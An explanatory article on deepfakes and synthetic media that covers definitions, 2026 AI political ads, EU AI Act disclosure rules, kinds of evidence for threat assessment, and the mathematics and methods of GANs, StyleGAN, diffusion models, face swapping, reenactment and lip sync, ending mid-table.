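# Generative adversarial networks and deepfakes: what evidence-based threat assessments conclude about synthetic media

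## What deepfakes are and what counts as evidence about them

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a person doing or saying something that did not happen. The word combines "fake" with "deep learning", which means training many-layered neural networks on large collections of examples. The best-known forms are face swaps, which replace the face in a video with another person's while keeping the original expression and movement, and voice cloning, which uses a sample of a person's voice to generate speech that sounds like them. Synthetic faces became convincing in the 2010s with the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to generate samples while another learns to tell them from real data. Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image, video or sound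 by removing the noise in steps. People have used these tools for sexual abuse, fraud and political attacks, as well as for films and jokes.

Experts have disagreed about the danger of deepfakes almost since the tools appeared, partly over facts and partly because people use the word for different things. Bateman (2020) pointed out in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that "deepfake" is slang with no agreed technical definition. He used the word only for video and audio, and treated deepfakes as one part of synthetic media. Synthetic media includes all images, video, audio and text that AI produces or alters, whether or not anyone means to deceive with them. A chatbot's poem and an AI-generated landscape are both synthetic media but not deepfakes.

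In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society, Paris and Donovan coined "cheap fake" for audio and video manipulated without AI, using ordinary software or none. The methods include Photoshop, lookalikes, passing off footage of one event as another, and speeding a recording up or slowing it down. Most writers now spell the term as one word, cheapfake.

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos onto which he had put the faces of female celebrities. Reporters at Motherboard, a technology site, tracked him down and published the first long article about the practice that December. By mid-January 2018, people in forums named after him had built FakeApp, which let users without technical skill run the algorithm, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*.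 Within about a year, easily available apps could "strip" the clothes from a photograph of any woman, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). By then people were using the word for more than face swaps. *Deepfakes and cheap fakes*, by Paris and Donovan, attributes the wider use to the news media, from which the public picked it up.

### Three borderline cases

In May 2019 a Facebook page called Politics Watchdog posted a clip in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to be drunk. Somebody had slowed a real recording of her speaking at a Washington think tank to about 75 percent of its original speed, according to Snopes' *Does This Video Show Nancy Pelosi Drunk and Slurring Her Speech?*, and one version drew millions of views. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press (2019) that this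 took no advanced technology: "Anybody can do this." The clip is a cheapfake, so any count of deepfakes would leave it out, even though it misrepresented a real person to a very large audience.

The opposite case is a flawless AI portrait that misrepresents nobody. In February 2019 Phillip Wang launched thispersondoesnotexist.com, which showed a new face each time a visitor refreshed the page. PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019) quoted Wang's explanation that the faces came from StyleGAN, a GAN by Nvidia researchers that built each one from a "512-dimensional vector", a list of 512 numbers. Such a portrait is synthetic media but not a deepfake, because there is no person whose actions it could falsify. It can still deceive if someone uses it as the profile picture of an invented voter or investor.

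A campaign ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas in 2026, shows his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported that the words come from remarks Talarico really made, that the scene is invented, and that a notice about the use of AI appears at the 20-second mark. The label changes what viewers know and may well change how much harm the ad does, but the ad is still a deepfake because it shows Talarico in a scene that never happened. Labels also vary. An earlier ad had an AI Talarico recite his own old social media posts, with "AI-generated" in small type in a lower corner (The Express Tribune, 2026). An attack ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, carried both a written and a spoken disclosure, according to Solender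 (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*.

European law classifies these cases differently. The EU's AI Act defines a "deep fake" as an image, audio or video that AI has made or manipulated, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make one has had to disclose that AI made or manipulated it (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). A subject counts as "existing" if it could plausibly exist, so an image of a nonexistent person can qualify, depending on the setting. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July, makers should consider what the foreseeable audience expects. Visitors to a site whose address makes clear that the person does not exist are probably not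 deceived, but people who see the same face on a dating profile are.

The Pelosi clip falls outside the Act because it was made without AI. If an AI editing tool had slowed it, the answer would be less clear. The guidelines count minor changes of playback speed as standard editing, but not changes that affect meaning, and making a sober speaker sound drunk surely affects meaning. The guidelines' examples of satirical deep fakes include an image of a politician in a humorous invented scene, so a European lawyer would find it hard to defend the Paxton ad by arguing that no viewer takes its scene for real footage. Satire still requires disclosure, though in a lighter form if its satirical nature is evident to the audience.

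The Act's definition of a deep fake is a poor basis for measuring harm because it has to cover advertising and journalism as well as forgery. Under the guidelines, an AI picture that makes a product look better than it is can be a deep fake, and would be counted alongside a forged speech. The Act also leaves out personal, non-professional use, so the hobbyists of 2017 would not have had to label their deepfakes. Even before the guidelines, *What constitutes a Deep Fake* (2024) had criticised the Act's definition for leaving a blurry line between legitimate processing and manipulation. The narrower definition, which covers only the use of AI to show a person in an event that did not happen, keeps the count closer to what people fear.

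### Narrowcast and broadcast

Bateman also divided synthetic media by how it reaches people. Narrowcast fakes go privately to a few chosen targets, as when a caller uses a cloned voice to ask a company's payroll officer for a transfer. Broadcast fakes reach a mass audience through social media or the news. Sexual deepfakes can be either, since some are shared widely, while an extortionist may send one only to the person it depicts.

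The two kinds pass through different channels, which offer different defences. Anyone can open a published video. The platform that hosts it can scan, label or delete it, and fact-checkers can compare it with the original. PolitiFact (2019) compared the Facebook post of the Pelosi clip with C-SPAN's recording of the event and gave the claim its lowest rating, and YouTube removed the video, according to FOX6's *Fake 'Drunk Pelosi' videos spread on social media* (2019). During a phone call, nobody else has the chance to check. Telephone networks, text messages and email are relatively unmonitored, and their defences mostly check the sender, by filtering spam or by testing whether a caller's displayed identity is real. The target has to judge alone and in a hurry, and Bateman expected many victims to blame any flaw in a cloned voice on a faulty line.

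Platforms may not remove a fake even when they can. Solender describes ads that use AI, without disclosing it, to show Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia getting beauty treatments. Ossoff said the ads should come down immediately, but Georgia law does not require a disclosure. The Express Tribune noted that Meta and X label some AI content but have replaced professional fact-checking with notes from users. Even a widely seen fake can be hard to refute. In Pelosi's case, reporters had watched her speak and a full recording existed. A deepfake of a politician's supposed private remarks has no original to compare it with, so the victim has to prove that the conversation never took place.

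Researchers are more likely to see broadcast fakes, which leave copies that anyone can collect, than narrowcast fakes, which enter the record only if the target notices and tells someone. Collections built from public material will therefore make political fakes look more common, relative to fraudulent phone calls, than they are.

### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about deepfakes rest on counts of incidents, on measured losses, on controlled experiments, or on forecasts and scenarios.

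The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising in the United States, has kept an unusually well-documented incident count. Its first tally of political ads that sponsors had generated or enhanced with AI, in May 2026, found 33. The next, in Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), found 164 by early September, and by 11 October the number was 220, with $137 million spent on them. The group followed news reports, searched for ads that carried an AI disclaimer, and watched for AI visuals in its own tracking. These methods would miss an ad that had no label or visible flaw and that no reporter had written about, and the project calls its figures an undercount.

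The way the ads were found also affects the other results. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reports that 48 percent of the listed ads carried a disclaimer in May. By September, 31 percent did. Because some ads were found by searching for disclaimers, the real share of unlabelled ads is probably higher than these figures suggest. The list's growth from 33 to 220 ads likewise reflects both new ads and better searching, but much of it must be real, because 20 of the first 33 had appeared only since the start of April.

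Not all of these 220 ads are deepfakes, because the project counts any ad with AI-made visuals. Solender's examples of AI ads include one in which the Tooth Fairy complains that she cannot afford New York. The spending figure is what sponsors paid for airtime, a little over 1 percent of the more than $10 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact estimated for all campaign advertising. It does not measure how many viewers believed a false scene or voted differently because of it.

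Other counts use different units. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) is a single entry covering a group of videos, notably those of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, whereas Wesleyan would count each ad. The entry's AI-written summary describes the ads as "eroding voter trust", which is a judgement about their likely effect. Testing that judgement would take a survey or an experiment.

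Measured losses are more direct evidence of harm, at least when the harm is financial. A bank knows how much left the account, and a police force can add up what victims report. It is harder to establish that a deepfake caused the loss. A victim who heard a familiar voice on a bad line often cannot tell whether it came from software or a good mimic, and there may be no recording to check. Even in a confirmed case, it is unclear how much the AI contributed, since criminals impersonated executives and relatives long before voice cloning, and some of the money would have been lost anyway. The totals also miss unreported cases and include losses only doubtfully attributed to AI. They leave out some of the worst harms, such as what a woman suffers when sexual deepfakes of her circulate at her workplace.

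Controlled experiments are the best way to establish cause and effect. Researchers could show the Pelosi recording at its true speed to one randomly chosen group and the slowed version to another, then ask both how fit for office she seemed. Because the groups are chosen at random, a reliable difference between them must come from the slowing. The same design can compare a deepfake with a cheapfake or a written lie, or test whether people can tell real faces from synthetic ones. But experiments are less realistic than everyday encounters with fakes. Participants know they are in a study, see one clip instead of a crowded feed, and face none of the pressure a scammer might apply to get a bank transfer. Fakes also change over time, so a study of how well people spotted face swaps in 2019 may not show how well they would spot newer ones.

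Forecasts and scenarios describe events that have not happened yet. Knowable Magazine quotes Farid on a fake video of Jeff Bezos announcing that he is leaving Amazon or that its profits have fallen, which could lead to stock manipulation "to the tune of billions of dollars." The scenario usefully shows one way harm could occur, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is, and no later event could prove it wrong. A forecast that gives a date and a quantity is more valuable because it can be proved wrong. Bateman openly used scenarios because hard data was lacking, and constrained them by starting each one from an existing crime and asking what synthetic media would add to it.

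### What a grounded assessment has to answer

An assessment, unlike a warning, makes that comparison with existing methods. In a 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang asked which actors would take up deepfakes and why they would prefer them to cruder fakes that sometimes work just as well. He then drew on the technical literature to identify what would hold them back, including the time needed to train a model, the supply of data, and the wish to avoid being identified. A grounded assessment should answer these questions and report what harm has been observed. It should also be dated, because a shortage of data or computing time in 2020 may have eased a few years later.

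Farid's scenario of a fake Bezos video does poorly by this standard. The actor could be anyone who wants money. A forged press release might move the share price as much as a video would, Amazon could deny either within minutes, and the passage includes no case of this happening. The danger may still be real, and the scenario is a reason to look for evidence, but it isn't evidence itself.

The 2026 campaign ads provide much better evidence. The actors are candidates and political committees, whose names are on public record. Their reason for using AI is also fairly clear, since no footage exists of Talarico crayoning over a Bible and a lookalike would be less convincing. The limits are mostly legal and uneven. Solender counts four states that prohibit certain political deepfakes and 27 more that require some disclosure, with no federal law on the subject. The evidence on harm, though, is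 so far limited to a count of the ads and a spending total, neither of which shows whether the ads changed any votes.

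## How a generative adversarial network learns to make faces

The two neural networks in a GAN have opposite goals. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that an image is a real photograph. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In this comparison, competition makes both sides improve until the forged notes are indistinguishable from real ones.

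Comparing the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police leaves out how much help the generator gets. Police don't tell counterfeiters what was wrong with each note, but GAN training gives the generator similar feedback. Software can calculate how the discriminator's score would change if any pixel of a fake were slightly lighter or darker, then work backward through the generator to find which of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to change. Goodfellow suggested in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the discriminator can be seen as a teacher rather than an adversary.

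### One round of training

Both networks start with random parameters, so the first fakes are meaningless patterns. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of random latent codes, and the generator turns them into fakes.
2. The program draws a batch of the same size from the real photographs.
3. The discriminator scores every image in both batches. The program then adjusts the discriminator's parameters slightly, so that the real photographs would score higher and the fakes lower.
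4. The program draws new latent codes, and the generator makes new fakes. This time the program leaves the discriminator alone and adjusts the generator's parameters, so that the fakes would score higher.

The program repeats this for millions of images. The 2014 method allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, but Goodfellow and his colleagues used one because it required the least computation. The generator never receives a photograph and learns about faces only through the discriminator, which makes it harder for the generator to copy the people in the training set.

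### What the two networks are optimizing

Goodfellow and colleagues described the contest with a single value function:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over latent codes z

D(x) is the discriminator's score for an image, G(z) is the image the generator makes from the code z, and the logarithms are natural. Both terms are at most zero. A perfect discriminator, which scores every photograph 1 and every fake 0, would bring V up to zero. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it.

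For a fixed generator, it is possible to work out the best discriminator. Suppose an image x occurs with probability p_data(x) among real images and p_g(x) among the generator's. A score of D for that image contributes p_data(x) log D + p_g(x) log(1 − D) to the value. This is largest where its slope is zero, which means p_data(x)/D = p_g(x)/(1 − D), and solving for D gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

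In an equal mix of real and generated images, D*(x) is the share of copies of x that are real. It is one half when x is equally common among the real and generated images.

Putting D* back into the value function and rearranging gives

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of each distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from an equal mixture of the two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give the same outcome. The JSD is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So a generator that lowers V against the best possible discriminator must also bring the distribution of its images closer to that of real images, and V reaches its minimum of −log 4, about −1.386, only when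 the two match.

Take a simplified case in which faces come in two kinds, with and without glasses, and the generator draws both perfectly but in the wrong proportions. Half the real photographs show glasses, and only 10 percent of the fakes do. The best discriminator gives a face without glasses 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 and a face with glasses 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833. Glasses have become evidence that a picture is real. The value is

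0.5 ln 0.357 + 0.5 ln 0.833 + 0.9 ln 0.643 + 0.1 ln 0.167 ≈ −1.183

That is about 0.203 above the minimum, and the divergence is half that gap, 0.102. Computing the divergence directly gives the same answer. The equal mixture of real and fake photographs is 70 percent without glasses and 30 percent with. The real photographs lie 0.087 from this mixture and the fakes 0.116, which average to 0.102. The table repeats the calculation for other generators.

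| Fakes without / with glasses | D* without glasses | D* with glasses | Value | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.333 | 1.000 | −0.955 | 0.216 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.357 | 0.833 | −1.183 | 0.102 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.417 | 0.625 | −1.344 | 0.021 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.386 | 0 |

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches the perfect match, but under strong assumptions. The discriminator must reach its best possible performance before each generator update, and the program must be able to adjust the probability of each image directly. A real program adjusts network parameters, each of which affects many images at once, so the proof does not apply to it.

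### Why training is unstable

The value function gives the generator only a weak training signal at the start, when it has the most to learn. The first fakes are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so D is close to zero. The discriminator computes D by squeezing a raw score into the range from 0 to 1, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that raw score has size D. A fake with D = 0.01 therefore gives the generator a signal of strength 0.01.

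Goodfellow and his co-authors instead trained the generator to raise log D rather than lower log(1 − D). The aim is the same, but the slope now has size 1 − D, so the same fake gives a signal of 0.99. This "non-saturating" loss made training workable, and StyleGAN, the best-known face generator, later used it. According to the tutorial, the reason for the change was practical rather than theoretical. With this loss, a single value function can no longer describe the game between the two networks.

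Eide, Solberg and Kåsen (2020), in *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks*, pointed out that this change reverses which fakes count most in an update. With the 90/10 generator above, the original loss gives a face with glasses a weight of 0.833 and a face without them 0.357. With the new loss, the weights are 0.167 and 0.643, so the kind of face the generator makes too rarely now has less influence. Eide and colleagues argued that this makes the generator prone to dropping kinds of image altogether.

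Another difficulty is that each network's progress can undo the other's. Ordinary training moves downhill on a fixed landscape, but in a GAN each network's steps change the landscape for the other. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* illustrates this with a game in which one player changes x to make the product xy smaller and the other changes y to make it larger. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both players continuously follow their own slopes, they circle that point forever, and if they move in steps of any fixed size, they spiral away from it. GANs often behave similarly, moving from one kind of picture to another without settling.

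The most common harmful result is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many latent codes to the same image or to a few similar ones. Goodfellow and his co-authors called this "the Helvetica scenario" in 2014. The tutorial describes total collapse as rare and partial collapse, such as many pictures of the same dog from different angles, as common. The top row of the table shows total collapse in the simplified case. The best discriminator would give any face with glasses a perfect score, but the generator makes none, so none of its fakes gets that score. When the discriminator learns to reject the one kind of image the generator keeps making, the generator may switch to another kind and collapse again.

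Researchers handled these problems for years with various tricks. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argued that a better loss makes most of these tricks unnecessary. The usual loss judges real and fake images separately, so the generator can succeed by pushing all its fakes just past one boundary. Their loss scores each fake relative to a real image, which keeps a boundary near every real example, and it adds penalties that stop the discriminator from responding too steeply to small changes in either. They tested it on composite images of handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common combinations. With the same penalties, a small GAN produced 693 of the combinations using the usual loss and all 1,000 using the new one. When they penalized the discriminator only on real images, training broke down with either loss.

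### StyleGAN

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, the network behind thispersondoesnotexist.com. StyleGAN has a redesigned generator but uses an existing discriminator and existing losses. Earlier generators took in the latent code only at the first layer, and the later layers turned it into a face. StyleGAN starts every face from the same small block of learned numbers and uses the code to control each stage of generating the image.

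First, an eight-layer "mapping network" converts the 512 random numbers into 512 new ones. The random numbers follow a fixed distribution that doesn't match how features are distributed in real faces. If the training photographs contain no long-haired men, a generator that works directly from the random numbers has to distort how they correspond to facial features so that no combination produces one. Changing hair length can then also change the face's apparent sex. The mapping network can undo much of this distortion.

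The drawing starts at 4 × 4 pixels and doubles in resolution until it reaches 1,024 × 1,024, with two layers at each size. At every layer, the converted code sets the "style", which scales and shifts all the features the layer has computed. Each layer also receives fresh random noise at every pixel, which it uses for details such as the placement of individual hairs.

Karras and colleagues showed what each scale controls by generating faces from two codes at once. When they took the coarse styles (4 to 8 pixels) from face B and the rest from face A, the result had B's pose, face shape and eyeglasses with A's coloring. The middle styles (16 to 32 pixels) controlled smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The fine styles mostly controlled the color scheme and skin and hair texture. A user could therefore change one aspect of a face and leave most others alone, which was difficult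 with earlier GANs.

StyleGAN also produced better images. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as an image-recognition network represents them. Poor quality and lack of variety both raise the FID, so lower is better. On FFHQ, a new set of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr, StyleGAN scored 4.40, compared with 8.04 for the team's earlier GAN. Training took about a week on eight graphics processors. The team released its source code and trained networks, so anyone could use them. Users could also pull the numerical code for each image toward the average face, which improves the typical picture but makes the set less varied.

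People have used StyleGAN's invented faces on fake social media accounts. A forger who wants to show a particular person needs further steps or a different method.

### The traces it left

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, noted that StyleGAN faces always have their eyes in the same place in the frame, which is easy to miss in a single picture. The generator probably learned this placement from the FFHQ training photographs, which software had automatically aligned and cropped. Yang and colleagues also saw hats that made no sense, glasses and earrings that blended into the skin, and odd collars and backgrounds.

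Other traces came from the network's design or from what it failed to learn. The first StyleGAN left blobs that looked like water droplets, and its successor removed them with a change to the generator, according to *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020). *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights* (2020) compared the reflections in a face's two eyes. Real eyes looking at the same light show similar highlights, but the highlights in GAN faces often did not match.

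Such signs are useful but easily lost. Yang and colleagues examined 10,000 faces from a company that trains its own GANs and found none of the common defects, though the eyes were still in fixed positions. Shifting or cropping the picture removes that sign. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) found that a check of eye position flagged some real photographs and missed generated faces that were not aligned. The researchers judged 303 unaligned Twitter profile pictures to be definitely or very likely generated.

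### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, the program mixes a random amount of noise into a real image and has a single network predict that noise. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network's prediction to remove a little of it, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times until a picture remains. Because there is no competing network, the training goal stays the same throughout, which avoids the oscillations of GAN training. Diffusion models are slower at making images, however, because they need many passes through the network and a GAN needs only one.

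*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) showed in May 2021 that diffusion models had overtaken GANs on standard image benchmarks. On pictures of cats, its diffusion model had an FID, for which lower is better, of 5.57 against 7.25 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs covering a thousand categories, it scored 4.59 against 6.95 for the best GAN at 256 × 256 pixels. The ImageNet result depended on "guidance", in which a separate classifier steers each step toward the desired category. Without guidance, the diffusion model scored 10.94, worse than the GAN. The guided model also covered more of the variety in the real photographs, scoring 0.52 against the GAN's 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

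Dhariwal and Nichol did not test faces, on which GANs compare much better with diffusion models. Huang and colleagues compared generators on FFHQ at 256 × 256 pixels using FID, where lower is better. StyleGAN2 scored 3.78 with one pass, a diffusion model that works on compressed images scored 4.98 with 200 passes, and their own GAN scored 2.75. FID is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and they had not yet shown that their GAN could scale to generating images from text. Still, the comparison suggests that diffusion models did not displace GANs by drawing better portraits. Their main advantages for a forger are probably range and convenience, since a user can describe any scene in words and the model isn't limited to one kind of centered, cropped face.

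Most current deepfakes are not made by a GAN alone. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from networks built for one task, such as swapping a particular face, toward general models that combine diffusion with transformers, the architecture behind chatbots. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also reports a rapid shift toward diffusion and toward hybrids of diffusion and GANs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 downloadable models meant to produce images of identifiable people, all variants of Stable Diffusion or Flux, neither of which is a GAN. The study looked only at those two families, so it could not have found GANs, but the count shows how much of the activity has moved to other kinds of model. The fakes in circulation are still a mixture, and *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected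 lip-synced videos, face swaps and diffusion images from social media and from users of a detection service.

### Where adversarial training survives

Adversarial training is now used mostly to make diffusion models faster. In distillation, a "student" model learns to produce results similar to those of a slow "teacher" model in a few steps, sometimes only one. A student trained to match the teacher pixel by pixel tends to produce blurred pictures, because when several images are plausible, averaging them keeps the pixel error low. A discriminator can learn to treat blur as a sign of a fake, so training against one pushes the student toward sharp detail. *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) uses an adversarial loss for video for this reason, with the same kind of paired comparison between real and fake that Huang and colleagues used.

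Discriminators have changed too. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes a common design that freezes a copy of a diffusion model and trains only small layers on top to tell real images from fake. The paper's "real" images come from a teacher model that takes eight steps, while its student model takes two. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) prepared its one-step generator with two discriminators, one for compressed images and one for finished pixels. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists many such systems, including the image generator SDXL-Lightning and a one-step video generator.

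The 2014 theory helps explain why adversarial training combines so well with score distillation, a rival method that uses no discriminator. The raw score of the best discriminator is log(p_data/p_g), so its slope at any image points toward images that are more common in the real data than among the fakes. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) notes that score distillation estimates the same slope by subtracting the predictions of two diffusion models, and it trains a one-step generator with both methods.

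*ROAD* (2026) uses only adversarial training to turn a text-to-image diffusion model into a one-step generator. Like a GAN, the resulting network makes an image in a single pass and is trained against a discriminator, but it starts with what the diffusion model had already learned about images.

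## How a real person's face is swapped or made to speak

A GAN such as StyleGAN generates faces of people who don't exist, but a deepfake needs the face of a particular person. The method that gave deepfakes their name produced that face with a simpler kind of network that had no discriminator.

### The original face swap

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns to copy its input. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the image from the code alone. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) reports that the encoder in the original face swap reduced a face crop of 64 × 64 pixels to 1,024 numbers. With three color values per pixel, the crop itself contains 12,288.

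A face swap uses two autoencoders, one for person A and one for person B. Each has its own decoder, D_A or D_B, but they share a single encoder, E. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce

average of ‖x − D_A(E(x))‖ over photographs of A + average of ‖x − D_B(E(x))‖ over photographs of B

where the double bars stand for the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. The encoder has to serve both people, so it tends to record what varies in any face, such as lighting, position and expression. Each decoder only ever draws one person, so it learns that person's permanent features.

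To make the fake, the program takes a frame from a video of A, encodes A's face and passes the code to B's decoder. The result, D_B(E(x_A)), is B's face with A's expression under A's lighting. The program blends this face into the original frame and repeats the process for each remaining frame.

Training never checks a swapped face, because there is no photograph of B with exactly A's expression and lighting to compare it with. The networks learn only to copy faces, and the swap works to the extent that the code leaves out the person's identity. Afchar and colleagues explained that a short code loses fine detail, which left the faces a little blurry. A longer code keeps the detail but also lets A's features through, so the result starts to look like A.

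GANs provided the remedy for blur. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the original network with two extra losses. One is the adversarial loss of a GAN, and the other is a perceptual loss, which compares images using an image-recognition network's representations of them instead of pixel by pixel. It is therefore a mistake to call the first deepfakes "GAN videos", though many of their successors used adversarial training.

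When hands, hair or microphones were in front of the face, Afchar and colleagues saw frames in which the swap failed altogether, left a large blurred area or gave the face a double outline. According to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), some later decoders also produced a mask marking which pixels belong to the face, which helps with such obstructions and with blending. The join between the new face and the old frame remained a weak point, and some detection software looks for it.

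The method was also slow. Afchar and colleagues reported that training on a single pair of faces took several days on ordinary processors. *OGAN* (2020) still reported training times of several days on high-end graphics processors.

### Swaps from a single photograph

Later methods don't need separate training for each pair of people. They take one photograph of B and a picture or video of A, and again produce B's face with A's expression and surroundings. They rely on face-recognition networks, which turn a face into an identity embedding, a list of numbers that stays similar across photographs of one person and differs between people. In a typical design, an encoder compresses A's frame, B's embedding rescales the resulting features, much as a style does in StyleGAN, and a decoder generates the new face. The generator is trained on many people beforehand, so it can swap faces that weren't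 in its training data.

Such a generator has to change the identity of the face in A's frame while keeping its pose and expression, and these goals conflict. Li and colleagues point out that a program that returned A's frame unchanged would preserve pose and expression perfectly but score almost zero on identity. They measured how well 14 pre-trained methods met both goals, using new 4K recordings of 1,291 people. For identity, they checked how often a face-recognition network matched the swapped face to the right person.

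With both people facing the camera in normal conditions, the best method passed this check 97 percent of the time and the two worst about 16 percent. The researchers then paired normal recordings with ones in which the subject turned their head, changed expression or sat in unusual lighting. All 14 methods did worse. The median pass rate fell from 77 to 64 percent, although the best method lost less than two points. Errors often appeared around the mouth, and some faces showed warping or visible seams. Because the published scores combine head turns, expressions and lighting, they don't show which lowered performance the most. The recordings did not vary obstructions such as hands.

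The type of generator mattered less than one might expect. One of the two diffusion methods scored 95 percent in normal conditions and the other 16 percent. The identity scores may also be too high for some methods, since a generator that gets its representation of a face from one recognition network could score well on another without convincing a friend of the person. The flicker check used 100-frame segments, a little over three seconds of video, so long takes remain largely untested.

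### Reenactment

A face swap puts a new face into someone else's video, while reenactment keeps the original person in the picture but makes them move like someone else. Afchar and colleagues describe Face2Face, an influential reenactment system from before the deepfake era. It needed a few minutes of video to build a model of the target's face, and could then transfer an actor's expressions to it live.

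*First Order Motion Model for Image Animation* (Siarohin, Lathuilière and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that needs only one photograph of a person and a "driving" video of anybody. Some earlier systems needed hours of labelled video of each person. The network trains on pairs of frames from the same video, learning to rebuild one frame from the other and a compact description of the movement between them. The videos need no labels because each rebuilt frame can be compared with the original.

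The description consists of ten keypoints, which the network chooses for itself. Each has two coordinates and four numbers that say how the area around it has rotated, stretched or sheared, so 60 numbers describe a frame. For every pixel z in the new frame, the network uses them to work out which point of the photograph to copy from. Near keypoint k this is approximately

source point = s_k + J_k (z − d_k)

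where s_k is the keypoint's position in the photograph, d_k its position in the new frame and J_k the matrix for the local change of shape. Suppose a keypoint at the corner of the mouth is at (100, 150) in the photograph and (104, 156) in the new frame. If the area only moved, a pixel six places to its right, at (110, 156), would copy from (106, 150). If a smile has also stretched the area sideways by half, the six places shrink to four and the pixel copies from (104, 150). The team's earlier model could only shift the area around a keypoint, and it handled large changes of pose badly.

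The photograph lacks some of what the new frame should show, such as the inside of a closed mouth or the far side of a turned head. The network marks these areas and fills them in from context, so the teeth may not resemble the person's own. The method also transfers the driver's movement since the start of the driving video rather than the driver's absolute position. This keeps the driver's face shape out of the result, but it works only if the photograph and the first driving frame show similar poses.

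Siarohin and colleagues trained the face version of their model on 19,522 clips. They then showed raters 50 pairs of animations, with ten raters for each pair. On faces, the raters preferred the new method to the team's previous one 68 percent of the time, and to an older rival 96 percent. The frames were only 256 pixels wide, and the raters chose the more realistic of two fakes, so the results give little indication of whether either would pass for real footage.

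### Lip synchronization

Lip synchronization changes even less of the picture. It redraws the mouth in a video of a person to match a recording of speech, and leaves the head, eyes and background as they were. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2020) reports that viewers notice a mismatch between lips and speech of as little as 0.05 to 0.1 seconds.

Prajwal and colleagues attributed the poor timing of earlier systems to their training losses. The lips make up less than 4 percent of the area covered by the pixel loss, so a network can reduce its error for a long time without getting them right. The best earlier system added a discriminator to check whether mouth and sound matched, but it detected mismatches only 56 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. It processed a single frame and was trained alongside the generator on flawed fakes, so it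 probably relied on the visual flaws instead of the timing.

"A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need for Speech to Lip Generation in ..." replaced the earlier discriminator with one that was trained on about 29 hours of real video and then kept fixed. The new discriminator converts five consecutive frames of the lower face into one list of numbers and the corresponding sound into another. The similarity between the two lists gives a probability P that the frames and sound belong together. The generator's penalty is −log P, which is 0.11 when P is 90 percent and 2.30 when P is 10 percent.

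Ordinary GAN training continually updates the discriminator so that it can keep up with the generator. In the experiment in this table, those updates made the results worse. A separate network measures the timing error, which is a distance between lips and sound, and lower is better.

| Frames seen by the judge | Judge updated during training: accuracy / timing error | Judge kept fixed: accuracy / timing error |
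|---|---|---|
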